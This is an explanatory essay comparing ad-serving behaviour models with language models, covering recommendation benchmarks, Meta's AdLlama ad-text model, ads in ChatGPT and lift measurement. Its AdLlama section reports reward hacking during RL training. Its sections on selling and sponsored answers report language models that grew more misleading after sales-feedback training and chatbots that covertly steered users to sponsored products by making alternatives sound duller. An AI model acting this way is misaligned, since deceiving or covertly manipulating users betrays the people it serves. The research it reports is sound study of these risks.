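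A language model that has not been trained on behavioural data may gain little from seeing a person's history. Chauhan (*Less is More*, 2026) gave four language models between 5 and 50 of a person's past purchases and asked them for recommendations. Longer lists did not significantly improve the recommendations, and quality scores stayed between 0.17 and 0.23. The test covered only 50 people, so it could have missed a small benefit. Meta's behavioural models, by contrast, kept improving as histories grew longer.

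The advantage of private data is also largely confined to the setting the data came from. *ORBIT* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,024 browsing sessions from volunteers in the United States, replaced each page with a similar public one to protect their privacy, and asked models to find the next page among 87 million. A recommender trained on Amazon book reviews had the right page in its top ten in 9 sessions (0.88%). DeepSeek-V3, a language model with no training on the task, did so in 13 (1.27%), but these numbers are too small to separate the two. The gap was wider in the top hundred, where the recommender had the right page in 18 sessions and DeepSeek-V3 in 38. Both did badly, but the recommender's training on data from one shop gave it no visible advantage on the open web.

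Ad-serving models learn from behavioural histories that most language models were not trained on. This difference comes from who owns the logs rather than from the type of model. Meta, which owns some of the largest logs, builds both types.

### Predicting what one person will do next

Researchers have compared the two kinds of model directly, but only on public data, because platforms don't share their advertising logs. The tests below use smaller models trained on records of behaviour, and none includes anything like GEM. I call these smaller models behaviour models only because they learn from actions instead of text.

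*Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using five datasets that cover clothes, news, short videos, books and music. Each model received up to 20 items a person had chosen before and estimated whether the person would choose another. The table gives the best average AUC for each approach, where 0.5 is guessing, and the time one prediction took on a single processor.

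| Approach | Best average AUC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no training on the task (GLM-4) | 0.623 | 9.7 seconds |
| Click model that uses only item identifiers (GDCN) | 0.683 | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Click model with item summaries from a language model (DNN) | 0.717 | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Language model fine-tuned on the click data (Mistral) | 0.758 | 7.7 seconds |

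The simple click model beat every language model not trained on clicks by about 0.06 or more, a very large margin on this measure. GPT-3.5 scored 0.523, barely better than guessing. But a language model trained on the same clicks beat all the click models, so training on behaviour mattered more than the type of model.

The fine-tuned language model took 7.7 seconds per prediction, about 5,800 times as long as the best click model. At that speed, a trillion predictions a day would require about 89 million of these processors, compared with about 15,000 for the click model. Specialised chips would lower both numbers, but the gap explains why platforms don't simply put a language model in the auction.

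The test put both kinds of model at a disadvantage. The language models are now old. The click models reduced each person's history to a simple average and had only 100,000 training examples per dataset, whereas Meta typically used 30 billion for each version of LLaTTE. A language model's general knowledge of books or clothes helps most when there is so little behavioural data to learn from.

*HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested next-item prediction on a larger scale, using Amazon reviews from 54 million people as a record of their purchases. For people who weren't in the training data, the two best behaviour models had the right product in their top hundred about 35% of the time. For purchases made after the training period, this fell to between 12% and 19%. Three small language models, which wrote search queries that a separate tool matched to the catalogue, scored 2.7%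 to 3.5%. Qwen3-235B, roughly 30 times the size of the best of them, did no better.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups had different test sets and the language models' results also depended on the search tool. Training on behaviour doesn't guarantee success either. One older behaviour model found the right product only 0.4% of the time, even in the easiest version of the test.

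*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) reports that the best language models tested were right 75% of the time when picking out products that people often buy together, a task that general knowledge helps with. They were right only 13% of the time when matching people to items as a trained recommender would. Because the correct answers in the second task came from the recommender rather than from actual purchases, the low score means that language models don't reproduce the patterns a recommender learns, not necessarily that they are wrong about people.

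More recent language models haven't closed the gap by getting bigger. *Vela* tested how well models could rank products by how likely a person was to buy them, scoring each model on how many of the real purchases appeared in its top 20. Models with between 31 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters all scored between 41.7 and 45.5. The AllSpark Team's training on behaviour added only 0.2 points, but it added 10.1 points on a test of summarising a person's profile and interests, where Kimi-K3 scored highest. Language models can evidently get much better at describing people with almost no improvement in predicting what they will buy. The team didn't test a specialised recommender, so it's possible that nothing would have scored much higher on the purchase test.

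Language models do better when they predict the behaviour of a crowd rather than an individual. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on browsing records from two online shopping datasets, with product names and pictures removed. The models had to predict what share of visitors would buy each product. Without any training on the task, the best language model achieved 85% to 89% of the rank correlation that the best conventional model reached after training on thousands of products. For predicting which products people would add to a basket, the figure was 66%, and ranking the products by a single statistic beat every language model.

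The language models did best when given summaries of 40 products side by side, probably because the comparison shows what is normal for that shop. This could help a company plan its stock, but it doesn't identify which advert to show to whom in an auction.

Psychologists have also trained language models to predict individual choices. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a version of Llama fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment. Critics replied that in some tasks Centaur still predicted well after they removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on understanding the task. That is a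 serious objection to Centaur as an account of how people think, but it would matter much less to an advertiser, who only needs to predict what people will choose. However, laboratory gambles and memory tasks are very different from shopping, so Centaur's success doesn't show that a language model could replace an ad-serving model.

Behaviour models with plenty of recent data from a platform usually predict a person's next click or purchase there better than a language model not trained on that data. A language model trained on the same data can match or beat them, at least when data is scarce, but it is far too slow for the ad auction.

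### What ad-serving models can't do

Manipulating someone usually takes more than predicting their behaviour accurately. A con artist, for example, works out what the victim fears, makes up a story and changes it when the victim has doubts. An ad-serving model outputs a probability. It can't hold a conversation, explain why a person did something, invent a false claim or plan a series of messages that build on one another. General language models can do all of these to some degree.

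Most ad-serving models also choose among adverts that others wrote, so they cannot show one that plays on a particular fear unless an advertiser has made it.

This limit matters less when there are tens of millions of adverts to choose from. If one works unusually well on anxious people at two in the morning, the model can learn to show it to them then, even if the advertiser never planned it. This is the best point in the forum argument, and it holds even if the model isn't intelligent.

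Meta's fully automated tools also choose an ad's audience and placement. By late 2025, advertisers were spending at a rate of $60 billion a year through them.

### Size and computation

Parameter counts make the two kinds of model look more alike than they are. GEM and Kimi-K3 both have trillions of parameters, but nearly all of GEM's are in its embedding tables. For example, a table with 256 numbers for each of a billion items would have 256 billion parameters. To process a history of 1,000 actions, the model would look up at most 1,000 rows, or one in a million, and the lookups would take almost no arithmetic.

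Large language models don't use all of their parameters at once either, but they use far more than ad models do. The largest Qwen model in the AllSpark Team's tests has 2.4 trillion parameters and calculates with about 95 billion of them, or 4%, for every token it processes.

Without the tables, GEM's network is closer in size to a modest language model, and Naver Webtoon's foundation model has only about 7 million parameters. An ad-serving model therefore needs much less computation per prediction, although a platform that makes trillions of predictions a day can use an enormous amount in total. Neither parameter count nor computation measures how well a system can influence people.

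### How the two kinds of system are merging

The results from Liu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a language model describes the items and a fast click model makes the predictions. That combination kept about 95% of the fine-tuned language model's accuracy. Meta already does something similar when it feeds summaries from Llama into LLaTTE. On the 2025 call, its finance chief, Susan Li, said Meta also expected to use language models in 2026 to label the topics of videos and posts more precisely, so its systems could match them to people's interests.

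Zuckerberg said on the same call that "three giant transformers" run the recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and adverts, and that Meta was working on combining them into one system. That system would learn both what holds a person's attention and what gets that person to buy. This isn't a plan to merge the ad system with a chatbot, since all three models are recommenders.

Some developers are also training language models on behavioural data. The AllSpark Team's training raised its model's score by 11.2 points on a test of writing search queries that find relevant adverts for a person, and by 4 points on average on general tests, including mathematics and science. If behavioural data caused the general gain, developers of language models would have a reason to want people's histories even if they never sold an advert. The evidence that it did is thin, because the version that learned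 from its own answers gained nothing on the general tests.

### The sceptics' reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found several widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems unconvincing. Many of the supposed problems seem to have existed before these systems. When technology companies change course after public criticism, that shows they respond to pressure, not that the critics were right. Recommender systems also don't deliberately plan in unfamiliar situations, and Shah considers such planning the core of the AI alignment problem.

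In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their post conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't strongly depend on it.

Another forum user answered Shah that social media companies have an incentive to keep people on their platforms for as long as possible, and can invest billions in reinforcement learning to do it. Shah replied that this was a good enough reason to raise the hypothesis, but not to conclude that it was likely to be true. That seems right, because the money and data behind a system show how much effort goes into influencing people, but not how much their behaviour changes. The head-to-head tests don't measure that change, or lift, either, because they only compare forecasts.

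Shah also distinguishes between harm as a side effect of maximising engagement and tools built to persuade, and is confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried. This is a problem for the forum argument's ranking of threats, which treats behavioural systems and generative AI as rivals. A persuasion tool could combine the two, using a language model to write the messages and a behaviour model to decide who sees which one.

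## Language models trained to sell

Meta has already built both parts of such a tool. Its ad-serving models decide who sees which advert, and in 2024 it tested AdLlama, a language model trained on records of what people had clicked to write adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama and what happened when advertisers used it.

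### Learning to write from clicks

AdLlama appears on the page where advertisers set up a campaign. The sock company types a sentence or two about its socks, and the model suggests several rewrites. The company can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the text in one advert. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

Meta launched this feature in November 2023 with a simpler model. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to imitate rewrites by a larger language model, which had followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". A later version also imitated rewrites by human contractors. The model learned from these examples how an advert is supposed to sound, but not how people respond to one.

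The data on responses came from tests that many advertisers had already run, trying several texts for the same advert while keeping the picture, title and audience the same. Meta paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as better. This produced about 7 million pairs, all from English-language adverts that had appeared at least 2,000 times on Facebook.

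Meta used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a piece of ad text and gives it a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to fit this rule:

**chance that text 1 gets more clicks per showing than text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))**

If two texts have the same score, each has a 50% chance of doing better than the other. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Chatbot developers use the same formula to learn from raters who compare two answers. Here, thousands of Facebook users take the place of each rater without knowing that they are rating anything.

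The reward model picked the text with more clicks in 57% of pairs it hadn't trained on, against 50% for a coin toss. Some of its errors are probably due to noise in the data. At a 3% click-through rate, an advert that appears 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and chance typically moves that number by about eight in either direction, so the text with more clicks isn't always the better one.

Reinforcement learning then made AdLlama more likely to write text that scores well. Training maximised this quantity:

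**score from the reward model − β × drift from the starting model − α × length of the text**

The numbers β and α set the size of the two penalties. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write adverts that were too long. If training went on for too many steps, the score kept rising while the writing got worse, with irrelevant or repetitive text. This is called reward hacking, because the training had begun to exploit mistakes in the reward model instead of improving the adverts. The team therefore kept an earlier version of AdLlama, which they chose using a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

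AdLlama gets no information about who will read its text. It learns which wording works on average. Any matching of wording to person happens afterwards, in the delivery system.

### What the A/B test measured

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The p-value was 0.0296, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good.

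It is more certain that there was a gain than how large it was. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Dividing all clicks by all showings in each group, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives click rates of 3.44% against 3.04%, a relative gain of 13%.

The test compared AdLlama with another language model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama compares with a human copywriter or with no AI tool. The result also covers all the direct-response adverts that an advertiser created during the test, including any with purely human text, which would dilute the effect of AdLlama's wording. But advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8), so part of the gain may come from giving the delivery system more to choose from and not from more persuasive writing.

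Clicks also fail to measure most of what matters afterwards. Jiang and colleagues at Meta describe the click-through rate as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear training signal. A line that makes people curious can earn clicks from some who never buy. The reward contained no term for accuracy, and the experiment counted clicks, showings, adverts and variations, but not sales or satisfied customers. Advertisers have to approve each text before it runs, and most would presumably reject one that described the wrong product, but they have less reason to reject one that exaggerates their product's merits.

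The first AdLlama learned only from adverts that people had written. Its developers suggest feeding the results of its own adverts back into training, so that it could try new styles and keep those that work. Its training would then be more like the constant experimentation that worries people about recommender systems.

In 2025 a team at the Chinese online retailer JD.com extended the method from text to pictures. They trained a reward model on clicks and used reinforcement learning to tune a model that generates backgrounds for product photos, with a separate objective to keep the background suited to the product. Language models can also write effective adverts without any click data. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that adverts written by language models matched human-written ones in personalisation and were more persuasive.

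### Selling to simulated customers

A sales pitch can win customers by describing a product well or by making it sound better than it is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models on sales feedback leads them to make false claims. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that push everyone to sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win.

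The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of electronic products from Amazon, 1,024 for training and 1,024 for testing. For each product, the model twice wrote out some reasoning and a sales pitch. Twenty simulated customers then compared the two pitches, wrote comments and picked a favourite. Each customer was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, with a different biography in its prompt.

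El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Throughout, they instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the pitches for the test products against the original descriptions. It agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 pitches.

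| Model and training data | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Most of the misleading claims were familiar ones. For example, the product description for a sports watch case didn't mention its material, and the untrained model also left it out. After training on choices, the model added a claim about "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone.

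The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different versions of Llama. The version trained on choices alone increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the version also trained on comments increased them by 5.9% and 14.0%. "Sales" here means wins above an even split in head-to-head comparisons, not purchases.

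The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When El and Zou ran the same check three times on the untrained Llama, the share of pitches that GPT-4o judged misleading varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. Qwen's results fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, because it became up to 57% more likely to mislead but made almost no extra sales.

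A second round of experiments gives stronger evidence. El and Zou replaced the customers' biographies with basic facts such as age, income and education. Llama trained on choices and comments then won 57.1% of comparisons, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. This time, all three checks of the trained model gave higher rates than any check of the untrained one. Across both kinds of customer, misleading pitches became more common in all eight comparisons.

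Training on an audience's approval made the models less truthful fairly consistently in sales, but not always in other tasks. When the models wrote social media posts about news articles, training for engagement raised the share of Qwen's posts with made-up facts from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%. A version with election campaigns mostly showed increases, at least with the biographical audience.

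Simulated customers are an obvious weak point because they can't discover that a case isn't silicone and return it. El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated customers' tastes. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy, which is close to the simulated result. But these people couldn't inspect the products either, and they spent no money. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

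How much it would help depends on what goes into the training data. A click comes before the customer has seen the product, so AdLlama's reward, like the simulation, doesn't account for what the customer thinks of the product afterwards. A seller could include returns and bad reviews in the reward, but these arrive weeks later and are far less common than clicks. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data, but they found no comparable block on training a model to sell.

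### How ChatGPT's adverts work

Unlike AdLlama, which writes adverts in advance, a chatbot could write its pitch during a conversation, in response to what the customer has just said. OpenAI, which launched adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, has so far been more cautious.

The business has grown quickly. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. Revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Meta earns $1 billion from advertising in about a day and a half.

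Each advert is a card below ChatGPT's answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, says only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans see the adverts. Advertisers can write a hint of up to 280 characters describing the conversations their advert would suit, but they don't buy keywords as they do on a search engine.

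Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to train for a first marathon without getting blisters. In its hint, the sock company says that its socks suit people preparing for long runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and looks for matching adverts. A language model trained for this job also nominates candidates, and Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes it as interpreting what the user wants over several turns. An auction then picks the winner, with bids weighted by relevance. As on Facebook, the price depends on the competition.

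A language model is therefore useful here in a way it isn't in the Instagram auction. It can infer a need for socks from a question that never mentions them, even if the person has no history of buying any. Speed also matters less, because a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer and the ad system can work during that time.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system uses the advert's text and the page it links to, as well as the conversation. If a user has personalisation switched on, it also uses some signals from the rest of their activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* says these signals can reflect the user's broader interests and preferences, depending on their country and settings.

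Advertisers can upload their own lists of customers or prospects, identified by email address or phone number, and either restrict a campaign to those people or exclude them, as OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains. A list must match at least 25,000 users, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*, so advertisers cannot use one to target a handful of named people.

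Like Meta, OpenAI lets shops report sales through code on their websites (a tracking pixel) or directly from their servers. OpenAI describes both as measurement tools in its *Ads* pages for developers, but the sales reports also give it the data it would need to predict purchases.

When OpenAI announced the adverts in January 2026, it said that advertisers would not see people's conversations and that it would not sell them users' data. It also said it would keep adverts away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. Under these promises, OpenAI's own system can still use a conversation to choose an advert, which is how the product works.

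### What other companies do with conversations

Meta can make money from chats without putting adverts in them. In December 2025 it began using what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of a person who talks to the assistant about hiking and later sees adverts for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or ethnic origin to target adverts. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

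Chat data differs from the logs that GEM and LLaTTE mainly use. A model given only visits to pages about a disease has to infer who is ill, whereas people in a chat often say that they are ill, what they are worried about and what they can afford. This makes Meta's list of excluded topics more important, and the list depends on Meta's software correctly recognising those topics in ordinary conversation.

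*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google put adverts in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December. *LLM Ads Explained* reports that Google and Microsoft fill the advertising space in their AI products with adverts from advertisers' existing campaigns, while the AI search company Perplexity has given up adverts.

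### Whether people notice

None of these companies says that it lets advertisers pay to change the answer itself. Researchers have tested what would happen if one did.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. The chatbot built a profile of the user from the chat. For each request, it identified the topic, picked one of ten products for that topic at random, and worked the product into its answer. The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no adverts, one with unlabelled adverts, or one with adverts labelled "Sponsored". Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter.

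Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people shown adverts noticed products or brands in the answers, but many didn't realise they were advertising. About half of those whose adverts were labelled "Sponsored" said they hadn't seen the label, and hardly anyone clicked on it. People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled adverts than with none, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. When they learned about the adverts, many called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

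The differences in ratings are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. The chatbot also advertised far more insistently than a company probably would, mentioning products almost eight times per conversation on average. Some participants asked it to stop. GPT-4o usually put the user's request ahead of the advertising, but GPT-3.5 struggled to. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the adverts changed what participants bought.

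### Whether sponsored answers change choices

A much larger study has since measured choices directly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

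Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The table's last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
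| Chatbot, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with search when the chatbot described every book neutrally. The share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Adding a warning and labels reduced that share by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. All five models had similar effects.

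In the transcripts, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and tied it more often to what the reader had said. They also added caveats to the competing books or described them flatly, but rarely made things up. The conversations in which the chatbot made the alternatives sound worse were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used. But it would help explain why labels did so little, since a label on the sponsored book doesn't warn readers that the other books have been made to sound unfairly dull.

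The stakes were low, however. Participants didn't spend their own money, and when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People are easier to steer when they don't much care about the result, and they might well resist more when choosing a laptop or a loan. But a real advertiser would have the advantage of being able to promote products that suited the customer, instead of random ones as in the experiment.

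People the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It may also mean that the sponsored books were about as good as the others, as one would expect if a computer had picked them at random. Once participants learned the experiment's purpose, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

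*Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the 23 leading models tested recommended the sponsored flight. Users can counter this, at least for now, by asking for a table of the options. A request of about thirty tokens defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side, but few people will think to ask for one unless they already suspect the recommendation.

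### The case for separate adverts

OpenAI would answer these findings by saying that ChatGPT's adverts work differently. Sam Altman, its chief executive, once called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort". The company now argues that adverts pay for free access and don't damage the product if they stay out of the answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the adverts "don't change ChatGPT answers". A separate system supplies the adverts, which appear as labelled cards.

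The book experiment supports much of this argument. The chatbot closest to ChatGPT's design listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. People who used it chose sponsored books only slightly more often than people who used a search engine. The match isn't exact, because ChatGPT labels its adverts and places them below the answer. But the results suggest that separating adverts from the chatbot's answers provides most of the protection, and that a label helps little once the chatbot itself promotes products.

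The separation is already less complete than it was at the launch. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advert talk to an agent that a business sponsors. People will know that they have clicked on an advert, and they are used to shop assistants who work for the shop. But if a business tells its agent to persuade, the nearest comparison is the group that got a warning and labels, where 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

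Other changes have added more adverts without changing ChatGPT's answers. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Advertisers can also bid through two outside companies' software, though OpenAI's own system still controls the adverts, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

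Researchers are working out how to put adverts inside language models' answers. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the winner of an auction gets a mention in the reply, and the prompt tells the model to connect the answer and the advert "very naturally". *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) says that platforms must mark where the adverts are, in line with US policy on deceptive advertising. These aims conflict, because an advert that blends in better is harder to recognise. *LLMAdBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this conflict by asking people to compare two answers and judge separately which advert is easier to notice, which they would be more likely to click, and which feels less manipulative. A company that trained its chatbot only on clicks would have no reason to consider how noticeable or manipulative its adverts were.

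Users would struggle to tell if a company quietly gave up the separation. In the book experiment, only 14.6% of the people whose chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasion reported any bias. An outside auditor would need to see the chatbot's instructions and logs, which companies don't normally publish.

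## How much targeted adverts change what people do

The book experiment could isolate the effect of persuasion because its software picked the sponsored books at random. An ad-serving model picks out likely buyers, so researchers can only tell what an ordinary online advert changed by comparing people who could see it with a random group who couldn't.

### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

Researchers usually express lift as a percentage of what people would have done anyway:

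**lift = (purchase rate with the advert − purchase rate without it) ÷ purchase rate without it**

Suppose Ana buys running socks regularly. She has a 10% chance of buying some this week without any advert, and a 10.5% chance if she sees one. Ben has just taken up running. His chance is 1% without the advert and 3% with it.

| | Chance without the advert | Chance with the advert | Extra purchases per 1,000 such people | Lift |
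|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10.5% | 5 | 5% |
| Ben | 1% | 3% | 20 | 200% |

A model that ranks people by their chance of buying picks Ana, whose chance is 10.5%, over Ben, whose chance is 3%. But the advert raises Ben's chance by four times as many percentage points as Ana's.

Say the sock company pays $10 for every purchase that follows the advert. A thousand people like Ana make 105 purchases, which cost the company $1,050. The advert caused five of them, so each extra sale costs $210. A thousand people like Ben make 30 purchases, which cost the company $300. The advert caused 20 of them, so each extra sale costs $15. The campaign aimed at people like Ana still looks better in a report that counts purchases, and it earns the platform more than three times as much.

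Adverts aimed at likely buyers can still influence what they buy. Someone who has spent the evening comparing mattresses may be very likely to buy one but undecided about the brand. However, a purchase estimate alone doesn't distinguish an undecided shopper from one who has already chosen.

### Training a model on lift

A platform could instead train a model to find people like Ben. Data scientists call this an uplift model. For a person with history x, it estimates:

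**uplift(x) = chance of buying if shown the advert, given x − chance of buying if not shown it, given x**

The platform can't read this number from its logs, because one person can't both see the advert and not see it, so it has to run experiments. In one method, a coin toss decides who sees the advert. People who see it and buy score +2, people who buy without seeing it score −2, and everyone else scores 0. Among 1,000 people like Ben, about 15 of the 500 who see the advert buy, compared with about 5 of the 500 who don't see it. The scores add up to 30 − 10 = 20, or 0.02 per person, which is Ben's two-point rise. A model that learns to predict the scores therefore learns to predict uplift.

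The scores are very noisy, though. If half of 1,000 people like Ana see the advert, it adds two or three buyers to that half, but chance typically moves the number of buyers in each half by about seven.

Finding out who responds most to an advert takes even more data than finding out whether it works at all. An experiment needs roughly 320,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 1% to 1.1%. It needs about 1.3 million to have the same chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference between the advert's effects on two equally large groups, such as older and younger people. A model that weighs thousands of past actions is in effect comparing a huge number of such groups.

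Experiments also cost money. Facebook doesn't charge advertisers for its lift tests, but it loses some revenue on them because it shows the control group the runner-up ad in each auction. *Close Enough?* describes this loss as small, since many advertisers compete for each space. Advertisers also don't like to miss potential customers, and in the typical experiment in that study, the control group was only 10% of the audience.

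Uplift models would save advertisers money, but they would also bring ad-serving models closer to what critics fear. A model that predicts purchases often selects people who would buy without the advert, while an uplift model selects people whose behaviour the advert can change. Some of them will not have heard of the product, and others may find it hard to say no.

Predicting the lift of a whole campaign is easier than predicting it for each person. The April 2026 revision of *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) does this with 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms. Its model learns how a campaign's features relate to its measured effect, then estimates the effect of campaigns that had no control group. Some of these features are known only after the campaign has run, such as how many people saw the adverts and how many bought after clicking.

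On campaigns it hadn't trained on, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar. Last-click counting, the usual industry method, explained 19%. It credits a sale to the last advert the buyer clicked in the previous seven days. When the researchers used the estimates to make decisions about campaigns, the model's estimates led to a different decision from the experiments in 8% to 12% of cases, and last-click counting did so in 12% to 20%. Last-click counting is therefore a very poor guide to how much an advert changes what people do, though it leads to the wrong decision less often than the 19% figure suggests.

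### What experiments on Facebook found

In a Facebook lift test, the platform randomly splits an advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. The advertiser's adverts compete in auctions for both groups as usual, but when one wins a slot for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. People in the control group therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign.

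Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, analysed 15 such tests from 2015, with 500 million observations in all. One of them, for a retailer, covered 25.5 million people over two weeks. In the group that could see the adverts, 0.045% bought something online, against 0.033% of the control group. (To protect the advertisers, the published rates are all multiplied by an undisclosed constant, which doesn't affect lift.)

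That difference of 0.012 percentage points is an average over everyone who could have seen the adverts, but only 37% did. Dividing by 0.37 gives a rise of about 0.033 points among the people who saw them. Their purchase rate was 0.079%, so without the adverts it would have been about 0.046%. The adverts therefore raised their purchase rate by 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%.

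An advertiser without a control group might have compared people who saw the adverts with people in the same audience who didn't. Gordon and colleagues put the lift from this comparison at 316%, although their purchase rates (0.079% and 0.025%) give a lift of 216%. Both figures greatly overstate the adverts' effect. The people who saw the adverts were older on average, more often married and more often women, and they used Facebook on their phones more. People who spend more time online see more adverts and also buy more online, and the delivery system adds to the difference by targeting likely buyers.

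A lift of 73% was unusually large. In the 14 tests that tracked purchases, the median lift was about 2.6%. The results ranged from −15% to 450%, and six were not statistically significant. Adverts had much larger effects on registrations and visits to a particular page. These actions usually cost nothing, and some people would never have found the page without the advert.

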